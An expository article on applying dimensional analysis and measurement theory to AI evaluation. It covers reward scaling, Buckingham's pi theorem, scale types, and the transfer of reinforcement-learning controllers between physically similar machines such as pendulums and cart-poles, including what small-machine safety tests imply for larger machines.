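# Measuring AI behaviour with numbers that do not depend on arbitrary units and scales

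## Units, scales and the arbitrary choices in a decision problem

Tests of artificial agents, such as robot controllers, game-playing programs and language models that carry out tasks on a computer, produce numbers like total reward, failure rate or percentage of human performance. Each number depends partly on what the agent did and partly on conventions chosen beforehand, such as how many points a success earns or how long a trial lasts. Physicists and engineers address the same problem with dimensional analysis, which replaces raw quantities with ratios that stay the same when the units change. Psychologists and statisticians developed the related measurement theory, which separates statements about the world from statements that are true only on one scale. Neither is used much in the study of AI. Perrier (2025) observes in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that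 evaluators of AI rarely engage with measurement theory, and nobody appears to have published a set of dimensionless quantities for the safety of agents.

Suppose a robot delivers ten parcels in one shift. Its engineers award one point per parcel, so they report a score of 10. A team that awards 100 points per parcel would report 1,000, and a team that awards one point per parcel but starts each shift at 100 points would report 110. The robot's behaviour is the same in every case, so the differences between the scores carry no information about it.

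### The robot's task as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In this model, the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

Suppose a robot stands at a depot with one parcel. It can cross a yard, which takes one minute, but one time in ten it gets stuck there and the parcel never arrives. Or it can follow the road, which takes three minutes and always delivers the parcel. The states are the places the robot can be, including "stuck in the yard". The actions at the depot are "yard" and "road". The transition probabilities are 0.9 for crossing the yard, 0.1 for getting stuck in it, and 1 for each stage of the road. The designer awards 10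 points for a delivery and subtracts 1 point for each minute. The designer also sets the time step to one minute, so the robot acts once a minute. An episode ends when the robot arrives or gets stuck. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions, and the return is the sum of rewards over the episode.

On average the yard returns 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 points and the road returns 10 − 3 = 7, so the best policy takes the yard. Many designers also discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives after n steps by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. This example does not use discounting.

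Doubling every reward changes the returns to 16 and 14, and the yard remains the better choice. Adding 100 points once per episode instead makes them 108 and 107, which also preserves the order. But if we add 1 point to the reward of every step, the yard returns 9 and the road returns 10. The best policy changes because the extra point per step cancels the penalty for taking longer. An admissible transformation is a change of numbers that leaves what they describe unchanged. Doubling the rewards is admissible, but adding a constant at every step is not, at least when one route takes more steps than another.

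### The pendulum and Buckingham's theorem

A unit is the amount that counts as 1 when someone writes a quantity as a number, such as a metre, a second or one point of reward. A dimension is the kind of quantity the unit measures, such as length, time or reward. Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionless machine learning*, describe the dimension as what stays the same when the units change. The same energy is 2.9 in joules and 29 million in units based on grams, centimetres and seconds.

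Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, note that science teachers warn pupils never to add a height to a weight, yet later train them to divide distances by times. Switching from metres to feet multiplies every speed by the same factor, so comparisons between speeds stay the same. In a sum of height and weight, the switch changes only the height, so which of two people has the larger sum can depend on the units.

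Suppose that the period t of a pendulum, the time of one full swing, depends only on its length l, the acceleration of gravity g and its mass m. These four quantities have the dimensions time, length, length divided by time squared, and mass. A product of their powers, tᵃ lᵇ gᶜ mᵈ, is called a dimensionless group if all its units cancel. Mass occurs only in m, so cancelling it requires d = 0. Length occurs in l and g, so b + c = 0. Time occurs in t and, with power −2, in g, so a − 2c = 0. Setting a = 1 gives c = 1/2 and b = −1/2, so the only dimensionless group is t√(g/l), apart from powers of it.

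Buckingham's theorem generalises the calculation. If a law connects n quantities and holds in every system of units, one can rewrite it as a relation among n − k independent dimensionless groups, where k is the number of independent dimensions. For the pendulum, n is 4 and k is 3, which leaves one group. A relation that involves only one group fixes its value, so the period equals a constant times √(l/g) and does not depend on the mass. This result does not require solving an equation of motion, but the constant (2π for small swings) has to come from mechanics or experiment.

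*Buckingham's magical pi-theorem* (Hanche-Olsen, 2004) gives a short proof of the theorem. The law is first written in terms of the dimensionless groups and k further quantities whose dimensions are independent. Changing the units does not change the groups but can give the k quantities any positive values, so a law that holds in all units cannot depend on those quantities. Hanche-Olsen also adds the pendulum's widest angle of swing to the list. Because an angle has no dimension, it forms a group of its own, and the constant becomes an unknown function of the angle.

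Counting the independent dimensions takes some care. In an example from Villar and colleagues, three velocities involve metres and seconds, but only in the combination metres per second, so the number of independent dimensions, k, is 1 and two ratios remain. A formula can be accurate and still depend on the choice of units. "A pendulum's period in seconds is twice the square root of its length" is accurate for lengths in metres, because the factor of two includes the strength of gravity in metric units. For lengths in feet, the factor is about 1.1.

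### Similar systems

Two systems of different size are similar if all their dimensionless groups have the same values. Results then carry over from one to the other, which is why engineers can learn from scale models. Sterrett, in *Physically Similar Systems*, finds this reasoning in Galileo. A character in one of Galileo's dialogues wants to know the length of a string that hangs from a height he cannot see. He counts 240 swings of a thread one braccio long (an old Italian measure) while a friend counts 20 swings of the long string, so each swing of the string takes 12 times as long. Since t√(g/l) is the same for both, where t is the time per swing, g is gravitational acceleration and l is the length, the string must be 12² = 144 braccia long.

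For flowing water, the relevant group is instead the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity (its resistance to flow relative to its density). Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly (2011), in *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science*, give the example of a submarine 110 metres long, moving at about 10 metres per second, with a Reynolds number of 1.13 billion. A six-metre model towed at half that speed reaches only about 30 million, roughly 1/36 of the target, and would be a poor guide to the turbulence around the real vessel. When the Reynolds numbers do match, results can agree closely. Bolster and colleagues compare friction in a 34-metre pipe weighing about 25 tons with friction in a tube weighing about an ounce, and the results agree to within about 2 percent over the range of Reynolds numbers that both experiments cover.

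Engineers often cannot match every dimensionless group between a model and the full-size system. A ship makes waves, so the Froude number matters as well as the Reynolds number. The Froude number measures inertia against gravity and depends on speed divided by the square root of length. In the same water, a model at 1/25 of full length would have to move at 25 times the ship's speed to match the Reynolds number, but at one fifth of the ship's speed to match the Froude number. *Similarity theory*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, explains that naval engineers match the Froude number and account for the Reynolds number by separate calculation. In practice, then, engineers must judge which groups matter. Bolster and colleagues hold that complete similarity is impossible unless the two systems are identical.

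Control engineers have carried the method over to machines such as a pole balanced on a moving cart. The delivery robot allows it too, once one treats reward as a dimension beside time. No published source stands behind the calculation that follows; it uses only the definition of return. Five quantities matter: the reward for a delivery, the cost per minute, the durations of the two routes, and the probability of getting stuck. They involve two dimensions, reward and time, so three groups remain. One can take the probability of getting stuck, the ratio of the two durations, and the cost of one yard crossing as a fraction of the delivery reward. Comparing the two returns shows that the yard is the better route exactly when

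(cost per minute × minutes saved) ÷ reward for a delivery > probability of getting stuck.

With the numbers above, the left side is 1 × 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.1. Now take a freighter that earns 10 million for its cargo and costs 1 million a day. It can take a one-day strait with a one-in-ten chance of failure or a safe three-day detour. This problem has the same groups, so it has the same best policy. Doubling all rewards does not change the 0.2. But if an engineer shortens the time step to half a minute and forgets to halve the penalty per step, the penalty becomes 2 points a minute, the left side rises to 0.4, and the highest risk at which the best policy still crosses the yard doubles from 20 to 40 percent.

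The step from physics to decisions needs some caution. Sterrett regards it as an open question whether the concept of similar systems applies outside physics, in fields such as ecology or economics. The count of groups is also correct only if the list of quantities is complete. If retrieving a stuck robot takes 50 points' worth of effort, the average return of the yard falls from 8 to 3 and the road becomes the better choice, although none of the three groups has changed. The retrieval effort therefore belongs on the list, and including it adds a fourth group.

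### Dimensional analysis in machine learning

The theorem is named after Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, who published it in 1914. However, a course note from MIT OpenCourseWare traces the method to Lord Rayleigh's *The Theory of Sound* (1877) and the theorem itself to A. Vaschy (1892) and D. Riabouchinsky (1911). Sterrett adds that Buckingham repeatedly acknowledged an earlier proof, and considers his general definition of physically similar systems the real advance of 1914.

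Machine-learning researchers later used the theorem to detect when a list of relevant quantities is incomplete. Kokar's *On Similarity Methods in Machine Learning* reviews COPER, a program that infers that a quantity is missing when the dimensionless form of a law makes false predictions. In Kokar's example, an investigator studies how far an object travels when it starts at a given speed and gravity accelerates it, but overlooks gravity. Distance, starting speed and time then form a single group, distance ÷ (speed × time), which should be constant. In one measurement, an object with a starting speed of 7.848 metres per second travels 12.753 metres in 1 second. An object that starts at 0.981 metres per second and travels for 8 seconds has the same product of speed and time, so it should also travel 12.753 metres, but it travels about 322 metres.

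COPER then searches for the missing quantity by trying combinations of length, mass and time with whole-number exponents between, say, −5 and 5, and checking which one restores the predictions. People still have to work out what the new quantity is. The test also assumes that the missing quantity stays constant during the experiments, so Kokar presents it as a good heuristic without a guarantee. An evaluator of AI agents faces much the same problem when two laboratories obtain different failure rates for one agent and the evaluator must find the condition that nobody recorded.

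The theorem fixes the number of dimensionless groups, but we still have to choose which ones to use. In Kokar's example, with gravity included, there are three natural ways to write the law of fall in dimensionless form. Two of them give a straight line, and the third gives a curve.

Villar and colleagues build the theorem into modern learning methods. They convert all inputs into dimensionless groups, train the model on those alone, and multiply its output by a combination of inputs that has the right units. If the units of the inputs change, the output changes accordingly, a property they call units equivariance. One benefit is that the model has fewer terms to consider. For the energy of a weight that swings on a spring, they list 187,500 candidate terms, of which only 286 are dimensionless. A regression on the 286 recovers the exact formula. When they add 500 random terms that have units,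 the regression fails to find the formula, and its error on new data grows about tenfold.

Villar and colleagues trained two neural networks of equal size to predict the motion of a double pendulum with springs. One network received ordinary quantities with units as inputs, and the other received dimensionless ones. On test data like the training data, the ordinary network did slightly better, with an average relative error of 0.0055 against 0.0061. The researchers then took the same test cases and multiplied every input whose units contain kilograms by a random factor between 3 and 7, which amounts to changing the unit of mass. The ordinary network's error rose to 0.3669, while the dimensionless network's rose only to 0.0089. The physics had not changed, so the ordinary network's predictions depended partly on the choice of mass unit. On a harder and more realistic test, using pendulums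 with a wider range of masses, springs and lengths, the dimensionless network kept a smaller lead (0.0435 against 0.1885). The dimensionless method requires users to know the units of every input and to include any relevant physical constants.

### Scale types and meaningful statements

Dimensional analysis deals with changes of unit, which multiply a number by a positive factor. Some scales allow other transformations as well. In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by the transformations they allow. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), he started from the premise that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate ways to record a length, and that one should use only statistics that do not change between legitimate representations.

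On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so we can apply any strictly increasing function to the values. Perrier's example from AI is a leaderboard, which shows that one model beats another but not by how much. On an interval scale we can choose both the unit and the zero, so we can replace x with ax + b, where a is positive. Celsius temperature is the standard example, and Perrier adds capability scores from statistical models of test results. On a ratio scale the zero is fixed and we can choose only the unit, so we can replace x with ax. Weight, training time and energy use are examples. Suppes and Zinnes add the absolute scale, on which both the unit and the zero are fixed. Their example is counting, since the number of people in a room is the same in any system of units.

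In this theory, a statement is meaningful if every admissible transformation of the scale leaves its truth value unchanged. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" may hold for 20 and 10 degrees Celsius, but it is false for the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50 degrees. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales, so if the temperature rose twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday in Celsius, it also did in Fahrenheit. A zero can be arbitrary in this sense and still be chosen carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* points out that choosing the fixed points for thermometers involved complex empirical work.

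When scores are ordinal, which agent has the higher average can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If one agent scores 0 and 16 on two tests and another scores 4 and 9, the first has the higher average, 8 against 6.5. But if only the order of the scores is meaningful, we could equally use their square roots, which preserve that order. The averages are then 2 and 2.5, so the second agent ranks higher even though neither agent's behaviour has changed.

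Returns raise the same problem. An agent with a return of 10 looks twice as good as an agent with 5. If every episode started with 100 extra points, the returns would be 110 and 105, a lead of less than 5 percent. If the choice between these zero points is arbitrary, "twice as good" has no meaning. Comparing both agents with a third gives a ratio that doesn't depend on that choice. If an agent that acts at random earns 0 on the original scale, it earns 100 on the new one, and the better agent's lead over it is twice the other's on both scales (10 against 5). But if each point stands for one delivered parcel and zero means no parcels, the return is a count, and "twice as many parcels" is true without a third agent for comparison. The scale type therefore depends on what the designer means by the numbers, which tables of results rarely record.

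### The arbitrary choices and what each one alters

The table lists the choices that most often affect the numbers researchers use to judge agents. Φ (phi) is any function that assigns a number to each state.

| Choice | Transformation | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scale | Multiply every reward by a positive number | Order of policies; ratios of returns | Size of every return |
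| Reward offset | Add the same number to every reward | Order of policies, if all episodes have equally many steps | Ratios of returns; the best policy, if episodes differ in length |
| Potential shaping | Add γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to each reward | The best policies | Rewards of single steps |
| Time step | Cut each step into k parts and convert rewards and γ to match | Events in real time, if the agent behaves as before | Number of steps; every rate per step |
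| Episode length | Let each episode run k times as long | The agent's policy | Total return; chance of at least one failure |
| List of actions | List one action under two names | The outcomes that the agent can bring about | Number of actions; behaviour of an agent that picks at random |
| Reference population | Replace the people whose scores fix the zero or the unit | The agent's raw score | The score relative to humans |

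Rescaling the reward, or cutting the time step with the proper conversions, describes the same task in different numbers. But a longer episode gives the agent more opportunity to succeed or fail, and new human players bring different abilities, which changes the comparison itself. No calculation can show that one episode length or group of players is as good as another. An evaluator has to decide what the number will be used for, then either hold the choice fixed or divide by it.

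Dimensionless numbers avoid only some of these problems, because a number without units can still depend on a convention. The discount factor is a pure number, yet 0.9 per minute and about 0.95 per half-minute express the same preference for early rewards. The number of actions is a count, so its scale is absolute, but it depends on how the designer wrote the list. Suppose the robot's designer lists the yard crossing twice, once for each of two gates that lead to the same path. A robot that picks from the list at random now crosses the yard two times out of three instead of one time out of two, and its average return rises from 7.5 to about 7.67. Any score that takes random behaviour as its zero also changes. The percentage of human performance depends on which humans played, even though all units of reward cancel in the ratio.

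Buckingham's theorem covers the rescaling of base units, but not a shifted zero, a finer time step or a duplicated action. A dimensionless number is invariant under changes of unit; invariance under any other change has to be shown separately.

### Translating one framework into another

Researchers also formalise reinforcement learning in different ways. Alexander and Pedersen, in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, list some of the variations: whether designers discount rewards, whether they mark the start of new episodes, which numbers may serve as rewards, and whether the available actions change from turn to turn. Most authors write as if these details did not matter, and Alexander and Pedersen ask when that is true.

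A framework here consists of a set of agents, a set of environments and a function that gives each agent's expected total reward in each environment. A translation from framework F to framework G converts every agent of F into an agent of G and every environment of G into an environment of F. The translation is faithful if one converted agent does worse than another in an environment of G exactly when the first original agent does worse than the second in the corresponding environment of F. Two further conditions rule out trivial cases. The simplest example is a change of unit, where one framework allows all whole numbers as rewards and the other allows only even ones. To move an agent to the even-numbered framework, one wraps it in a function that halves each reward before the agent receives it.

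A faithful translation preserves rankings, much as an ordinal scale does. Alexander and Pedersen also describe a stricter kind, the scaling transformation, which preserves ratios such as "at least twice as good". To compare agents across all environments at once, they treat each environment as a voter that votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, and they fix a rule for which sets of voters count as a majority. They prove that a faithful translation preserves the outcome of these elections, provided one carries the majority rule over too.

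The main result concerns whether agents and environments may use chance, a choice that seems even more harmless than the time step. Combining the two options for agents with the two for environments gives four frameworks and twelve possible translations from one to another. Five of these translations exist, and no two frameworks translate in both directions. The proof uses the fact that if environments may use chance, one can mix two of them in any proportion and obtain an endless rising series of expected rewards that stays below a fixed value. If neither agent nor environment uses chance and all rewards are whole numbers, every total is a whole number, so an endless rising series of totals must eventually pass any fixed value. No faithful translation can match the first kind of series with the second.

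The result assumes that rewards are whole numbers. Alexander and Pedersen do not know whether it would hold if rewards could be fractions, so the obstacle may come more from this restriction than from the role of chance. Designers of practical systems do not usually restrict rewards to whole numbers, though games that award +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move satisfy the condition.

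## Controllers moved between machines of different size

Robot control is the only area where researchers have applied dimensional analysis directly to reinforcement learning. A controller is a policy that receives measurements such as a machine's position and speed many times a second and returns a force or a torque (a turning force). Engineers would like to train controllers on small, cheap machines, where a failure does little damage, and then use them on large ones. If the controller is a formula, an engineer can easily adapt it by putting in new values for mass and length. But reinforcement learning usually produces a neural network or a long table of numbers, where an engineer can't find the mass and change it.

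### The policy as a physical law

Girard (2023), in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, treats a policy as a physical law. One example is a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, which has to swing up and balance upside down. The best torque at any moment depends on the pendulum's angle and angular speed. It also depends on quantities that stay fixed during the task, which Girard calls the context: the pendulum's mass m, its length l, gravitational acceleration g, the largest torque the motor can produce, and a weight q, also in units of torque, that sets how strongly the designer penalises leaning compared with effort.

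Together with the applied torque, these are eight quantities in three dimensions, so Buckingham's theorem leaves five groups. They are the angle, the angular speed times √(l/g), and the applied torque, the largest torque and q, each divided by mgl, the torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum when it is horizontal. The groups for the largest torque and for q describe the context. If two pendulums agree in both, they have the same best policy in dimensionless form, and Girard proves that an engineer can turn one pendulum's policy into the other's by rescaling its inputs and outputs. The proof holds for any form of policy, including neural networks, tables and policies that jump from one action to another. The inputs and outputs must be physical, so the proof does not cover a policy for playing chess, to use Girard's example.

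The context also includes the designer's goal, expressed through the penalty weight q. In one of Girard's examples, the pendulum's length doubles. The longer pendulum is similar to the original only if the motor's maximum torque rises from 5 to 10 newton metres and q rises from 1 to 2. If the designer fits the stronger motor but leaves q at 1, the task is no longer equivalent to the original.

Girard checked the theorem by computing the best torque for every point on a grid of 501 angles and 501 angular speeds. The nine contexts formed three families, each with an ordinary pendulum, one twice as long and one twice as heavy, all sharing the same dimensionless groups. Within each family, the policies agreed in dimensionless form, apart from small errors due to the grid. The same was true of nine versions of a car that has to reach a position on a slippery surface. For a simplified pendulum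 whose best policy has a known formula, Girard also shows that rescaling the policy is equivalent to putting the new mass and length into the formula.

### Similar decision processes

Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025), in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, apply the idea to decision processes and define a dimensionless Markov decision process as one whose states and actions are all dimensionless. Kir Hromatko, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC*, also convert the rewards and any random disturbances. They call two decision processes similar if both have the same dimensionless form. A solution to one then also solves the other, once the states and actions are converted.

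Dividing a quantity by a scaling factor, a combination of context quantities with the same units, makes it dimensionless. The standard exercise is the cart-pole, a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to it. The controller pushes the cart left or right to swing the pole up and keep it upright. Kir Hromatko and colleagues describe the machine by five fixed quantities: the mass of the cart m_c, the mass of the pole m_p, the length of the pole l, a friction coefficient μ in kilograms per second, and gravity g. Because these five quantities involve three dimensions (mass, length and time), they form two independent dimensionless groups. With m_c, l and g as the scaling variables, the first group is m_p/m_c.

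The other group has the form μ m_cᵃ lᵇ gᶜ. As with the period of the pendulum, we choose the exponents so that the units of mass, length and time cancel. This gives a = −1, b = 1/2 and c = −1/2, so the group is (μ/m_c)√(l/g).

Engineers can rarely change friction or gravity. If they make the pole four times as long, √(l/g) doubles, so they have to double the cart's mass to keep the friction group constant. They also have to double the pole's mass to keep the ratio of the masses constant. The table gives the scaling factors for a machine with a 1-metre pole and a 1-kilogram cart, and for the similar machine with a 4-metre pole and a 2-kilogram cart.

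| Quantity | Scaling factor | 1-metre pole | 4-metre pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | l | 1 m | 4 m |
| Cart speed | √(gl) | 3.13 m/s | 6.26 m/s |
| Angular speed of the pole | √(g/l) | 3.13 rad/s | 1.57 rad/s |
| Force | m_c g | 9.8 N | 19.6 N |
| Time | √(l/g) | 0.32 s | 0.64 s |

The task's limits must scale too, with a track four times as long and a maximum force twice as large. The time step also doubles, so a controller that acts every 20 milliseconds on the small machine acts every 40 milliseconds on the large one. The discount factor per step then stays the same, but an engineer who kept the old time step would have to convert it.

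The pole of the similar machine is four times as long as the small machine's but only twice as heavy, so it has to be thinner or made of lighter material. An enlarged copy of the small machine, four times as large in every direction and made of the same materials, would instead have masses 64 times as large. Its friction group would fall to 1/32 of the small machine's value unless the friction coefficient rose 32-fold.

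### From measurement to force

A dimensionless controller observes the state, divides it by the scaling factors, chooses a dimensionless action, and converts that action back into physical units. Suppose the 4-metre machine's cart is 0.8 metres right of centre and moving at 1 metre per second, while its pole leans 10 degrees and turns at 0.5 radians per second. Dividing by the scaling factors gives 0.2 for the position, 0.16 for the speed and 0.32 for the angular speed. The angle has no units and stays as it is. If the policy outputs a dimensionless force of 0.5, the motor must push with 0.5 × 19.6 = 9.8 newtons.

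The method also works, without retraining, for a controller already trained in ordinary units. In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025) convert the state of the new machine into the equivalent state of the old one, feed it to the old policy, and convert the output back. In the example, the old policy would receive a position of 0.2 metres, a speed of 0.5 metres per second, an angle of 10 degrees and an angular speed of 1 radian per second. It would output a force of 4.9 newtons, and the large machine would apply twice that.

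### Exactly similar machines

Kir Hromatko and colleagues changed the size of a cart-pole in the middle of training. They used model predictive control, in which the controller plans a few steps ahead with a model of the machine, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their controller planned only five steps ahead, too few to swing the pole up, so a neural network trained by reinforcement learning supplied a target angle. Training began with a 0.8-metre pole and switched to a similar machine with a pole of either 0.1 or 5 metres. The masses and the time step of the 5-metre machine are 2.5 times those of the original. Over five runs, the dimensionless controller continued to improve after the switch, using data from both machines. The controller in ordinary units lost almost all its progress. Even after full training, it failed to swing the pole up when the size changed slightly.

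In a second experiment, the team tuned a racing controller on a car 6 centimetres long, weighing 43 grams. An optimisation method used 50 trials to choose how strongly to penalise errors in progress, sideways position and heading. With the same settings, a car 4 metres long, weighing 1,500 kilograms, immediately drove round an enlarged version of the track on a path resembling the known fastest line. The dimensionless groups for this problem include constants for the car's motor and its resistance to motion, so a real car of that size would need matching constants too.

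Both experiments took place in simulation, and the controllers planned with the same equations that the simulator used. Two exactly similar machines have identical equations in dimensionless form, so the agreement between their results follows from the algebra. Such a test can expose a programming error, but it provides little evidence about real machines, which have flexible parts, worn bearings and other features that the equations leave out.

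Pascoa and colleagues built a pendulum from a motor and a carbon tube, with metal plates that could slide along the tube. They trained a neural network in simulation for a mass of 1.07 kilograms, a length of 37 centimetres and a maximum torque of 1.6 newton metres. Two other settings of the real device nearly matched the original in the ratio of maximum torque to mgl (mass times gravitational acceleration times length). One was lighter and shorter (0.74 kilograms, 31 centimetres) and the other heavier and longer (1.73 kilograms, 44 centimetres), but the ratio was about 0.41 for all three. The rescaled policy worked on both without further training, which is the best evidence so far that exact transfer works on real hardware. The range of sizes was small, however, with the longest pendulum only about 1.4 times as long as the shortest.

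### Machines that are only close

Girard's theorem gives no guarantee when the groups differ, as they usually do in practice. Pascoa and colleagues therefore also tested pendulums outside the similar family. In simulation, they varied mass, length and largest torque from a tenth to ten times their original values. The rescaled policy earned more reward in a wider range of cases than a naive transfer, which uses the old policy unchanged, and the same held for the physical pendulum. The rescaled policy was no longer the best possible one outside this family, although extra torque did no harm because the old policy left it unused.

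The researchers compare the two policies only on the same machine, because total rewards are directly comparable between similar machines but not between dissimilar ones. If a weak motor needs longer to lift its pendulum, a lower reward may reflect a harder task rather than a worse policy.

Their largest test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. They took a controller that others had trained, changed the runner's mass and leg length by factors between one half and two, and varied its body length independently. When the new runner was a scaled copy of the original, the rescaled controller performed as well as it had on the original. Changing body length alone does not affect the scaling factors, which depend on total mass, leg length and gravity, so the method does not correct for it. Performance then depends on how robust the original controller is, and it was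 more robust to a long body, which is less likely to tip over, than to a short one.

Charvet and colleagues trained the controller in dimensionless form from the start. Their learner fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction, and uses the model to improve the policy. They trained it on a single pendulum (1 metre, 1 kilogram) and a single cart-pole (a 1-metre pole of 0.1 kilograms). They then changed the lengths and masses and ran each controller for 100 episodes at each setting. The ordinary controller worked on a fair range of pendulums, but the dimensionless one worked on more, including masses of up to 2.4 kilograms when the pendulum was shorter than 0.9 metres. Its advantage was larger on the cart-pole.

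Several details make these results hard to interpret. An episode counted as a success if the machine was nearly at rest at the last step, so a pendulum that hung motionless would also have passed. The context contained the length and mass of the pole but not the mass of the cart, and a heavier pole on the same cart is not a similar system. The printed table of groups divides the cart's speed by the length of the pole, which leaves a unit of "per second". If the experiments used that group, the controller was not fully dimensionless. For one of HalfCheetah's reward weights, Pascoa and colleagues also print a group whose units do not cancel. An evaluator can easily find such slips by multiplying out the units, and should do so before relying on a published list of groups.

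A controller can fail when a single dimensionless group differs from the value it was developed for. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) tested a controller for jets on a cylinder in a stream. The controller was developed at a Reynolds number of 100 and scored −0.618 when run unchanged at 250. After a limited further search, the adapted controller scored 0.243 on the same task.

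Two machines with a common design are not necessarily similar either. In *Efficient Transfer Learning of Robot Dynamic Models Using Morphological Similarity*, Kupyn, Hamamatsu and colleagues (2026) studied two underwater robots with the same layout of four flapping fins. The larger is 3.3 times as long and 14.7 times as heavy as the smaller, whereas an exact enlargement would be about 37 times as heavy. The team trained neural networks on data in ordinary units to estimate a robot's velocity from its sensors and fin movements. A network trained only on the large robot had a typical error of 0.095 metres per second in the small robot's forward speed, compared with 0.033 for one trained on the small robot. A method that aligned the data from both robots, without measured velocities from the small one, reduced the error to 0.060, but its errors in sideways speed and turning were larger than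 those of the network trained only on the large robot.

The list of relevant quantities may also be incomplete. In *Using the Buckingham π Theorem for Multi-System Transfer Learning*, Therrien, Lecompte and Girard (2023) trained models to predict where a braking car comes to rest, using pooled data from three small vehicles. In a simulation where they knew every relevant quantity, dimensionless models were 4.8 times as accurate as ordinary ones. In 540 braking tests with each real vehicle, on three surfaces, they were only 1.11 times as accurate. When models trained on one real vehicle had to predict another, the dimensionless ones were 1.05 times as accurate on average, and their error in forward distance was larger, at 0.38 metres compared with 0.30. The measurements were noisy and the tyres behaved in complex ways, but Therrien and colleagues mainly blame the gap between the real tyres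 and their assumptions, including the list of inputs, which left out the stiffness of the suspension, for example.

### What a safe test on a small machine can show

All four papers on controller transfer measure performance, but the definition of similarity also has a consequence for safety. Suppose the small cart-pole completes 1,000 trials and its cart never hits the end of the track. If the large machine is exactly similar, both machines have the same transition probabilities in dimensionless form. Any dimensionless policy then leads to the same dimensionless outcomes with the same probabilities on both, provided the trials start from corresponding states. The 1,000 trials are therefore as much evidence about the large machine as about the small one. The statistical uncertainty is also the same, since 1,000 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure probability of about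 0.3 percent.

This inference requires the disturbances to scale as well. With the scaling factors in the table, a gust of 1 newton on the small cart corresponds to 2 newtons on the large cart, a sensor error of 1 centimetre to 4 centimetres, and a computing delay of 10 milliseconds to 20 milliseconds. If the large machine has the same sensors and computer as the small one, its errors and delays are relatively smaller, which probably makes it safer. Wind is harder to judge because the force on a pole depends on its surface as well as its mass.

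Even with perfect similarity, only events that can be defined in dimensionless terms, such as the cart hitting the end of the track, keep their probability. The probability that the cart injures someone can change, because the large cart has twice the mass and moves twice as fast at the corresponding moment, which gives it eight times the kinetic energy. Bystanders also do not scale with the machine, so someone standing 2 metres from the track is two pole lengths from the small machine but only half a pole length from the large one. An engineer worried about injuries has to include the person's distance and the energy a body can absorb among the relevant quantities, and with the same bystander the two machines are then no longer similar.

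When two machines' dimensionless groups match only approximately, a safe test on one supports a much weaker conclusion about the other. The test shows that the policy was safe at one point in the space of dimensionless groups, but its behaviour nearby depends on how sensitive it is to each group. Kir Hromatko and colleagues expect small mismatches to have little effect in some cases and suggest estimating that effect with a sensitivity analysis. To assess safety, the analysis would have to track the probability of failure rather than average performance, because a controller's average reward can stay high while rare crashes become more frequent.

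### Distance between dimensionless groups

A next step is to measure how far a test is from deployment. Pascoa and colleagues define the distance between two contexts as the Euclidean distance between their lists of dimensionless groups, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Two machines are similar exactly when this distance is zero. Kir Hromatko and colleagues also propose using such a distance to judge whether an existing controller suits a new machine. Neither team plots performance against the distance.

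The distance between two machines depends on which dimensionless groups one chooses. *AI Buckingham* (2026), which describes a system that searches for useful groups, stresses that the theorem permits infinitely many sets and gives no reason to prefer one. Suppose the pole of a test machine weighs 0.1 times as much as its cart, while two candidates for deployment have ratios of 0.05 and 0.2. The differences are 0.05 and 0.1, so the candidate with the lighter pole seems closer. If an engineer divides the cart's mass by the pole's instead, the test machine has a ratio of 10 and the candidates have 20 and 5, so the candidate with the heavier pole seems closer. Taking logarithms removes this conflict, since both candidates differ from the test machine by a factor of two. But the distance still depends on the choice of groups, because an engineer may also square a group, which doubles its logarithmic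 distance, or combine two groups into a new one. Only a distance of zero stays the same for every choice.

The groups also differ in importance, depending on their values. Girard shows this with the ratio of the largest torque to the weight q. When the ratio is above about 10, the best policy rarely needs full torque, so the motor's limit hardly matters. Below about 0.1, the policy almost always uses full torque, and q hardly matters. When q/mgl is 0.1, raising the largest torque from 1 to 5 times mgl changes that group by 4 but leaves the best policy nearly unchanged. When the largest torque is half of mgl, raising q/mgl from 0.1 to 1 is a change of only 0.9, yet the policy goes from never reaching the torque limit to almost always being at it. Girard calls these regions regimes and compares them with slow air flow, where engineers can ignore the speed of sound.

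A distance also doesn't show the direction of a difference between machines. Extra torque did not harm the transferred pendulum policy, but the policy can fail if the motor is too weak to follow its commands. An evaluator would therefore learn more from the separate ratios, and whether each is higher or lower on the deployed machine, than from a single total.

Data from real machines offer one way to weight the groups. Brennan and Alleyne (2000), in *Robust Scalable Vehicle Control via Non-Dimensional Vehicle Dynamics*, computed the groups for 44 published sets of vehicle data. The vehicles lay scattered around a line through the space of possible groups. This gave the researchers an "average" vehicle and a largest expected deviation from it, so they could aim for a controller that works across the whole spread. An evaluator could then judge the size of a difference between test and deployment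 by comparing it with the differences among actual vehicles. The result would depend on which vehicles are in the collection, though, and a new kind of vehicle could lie far outside their range.

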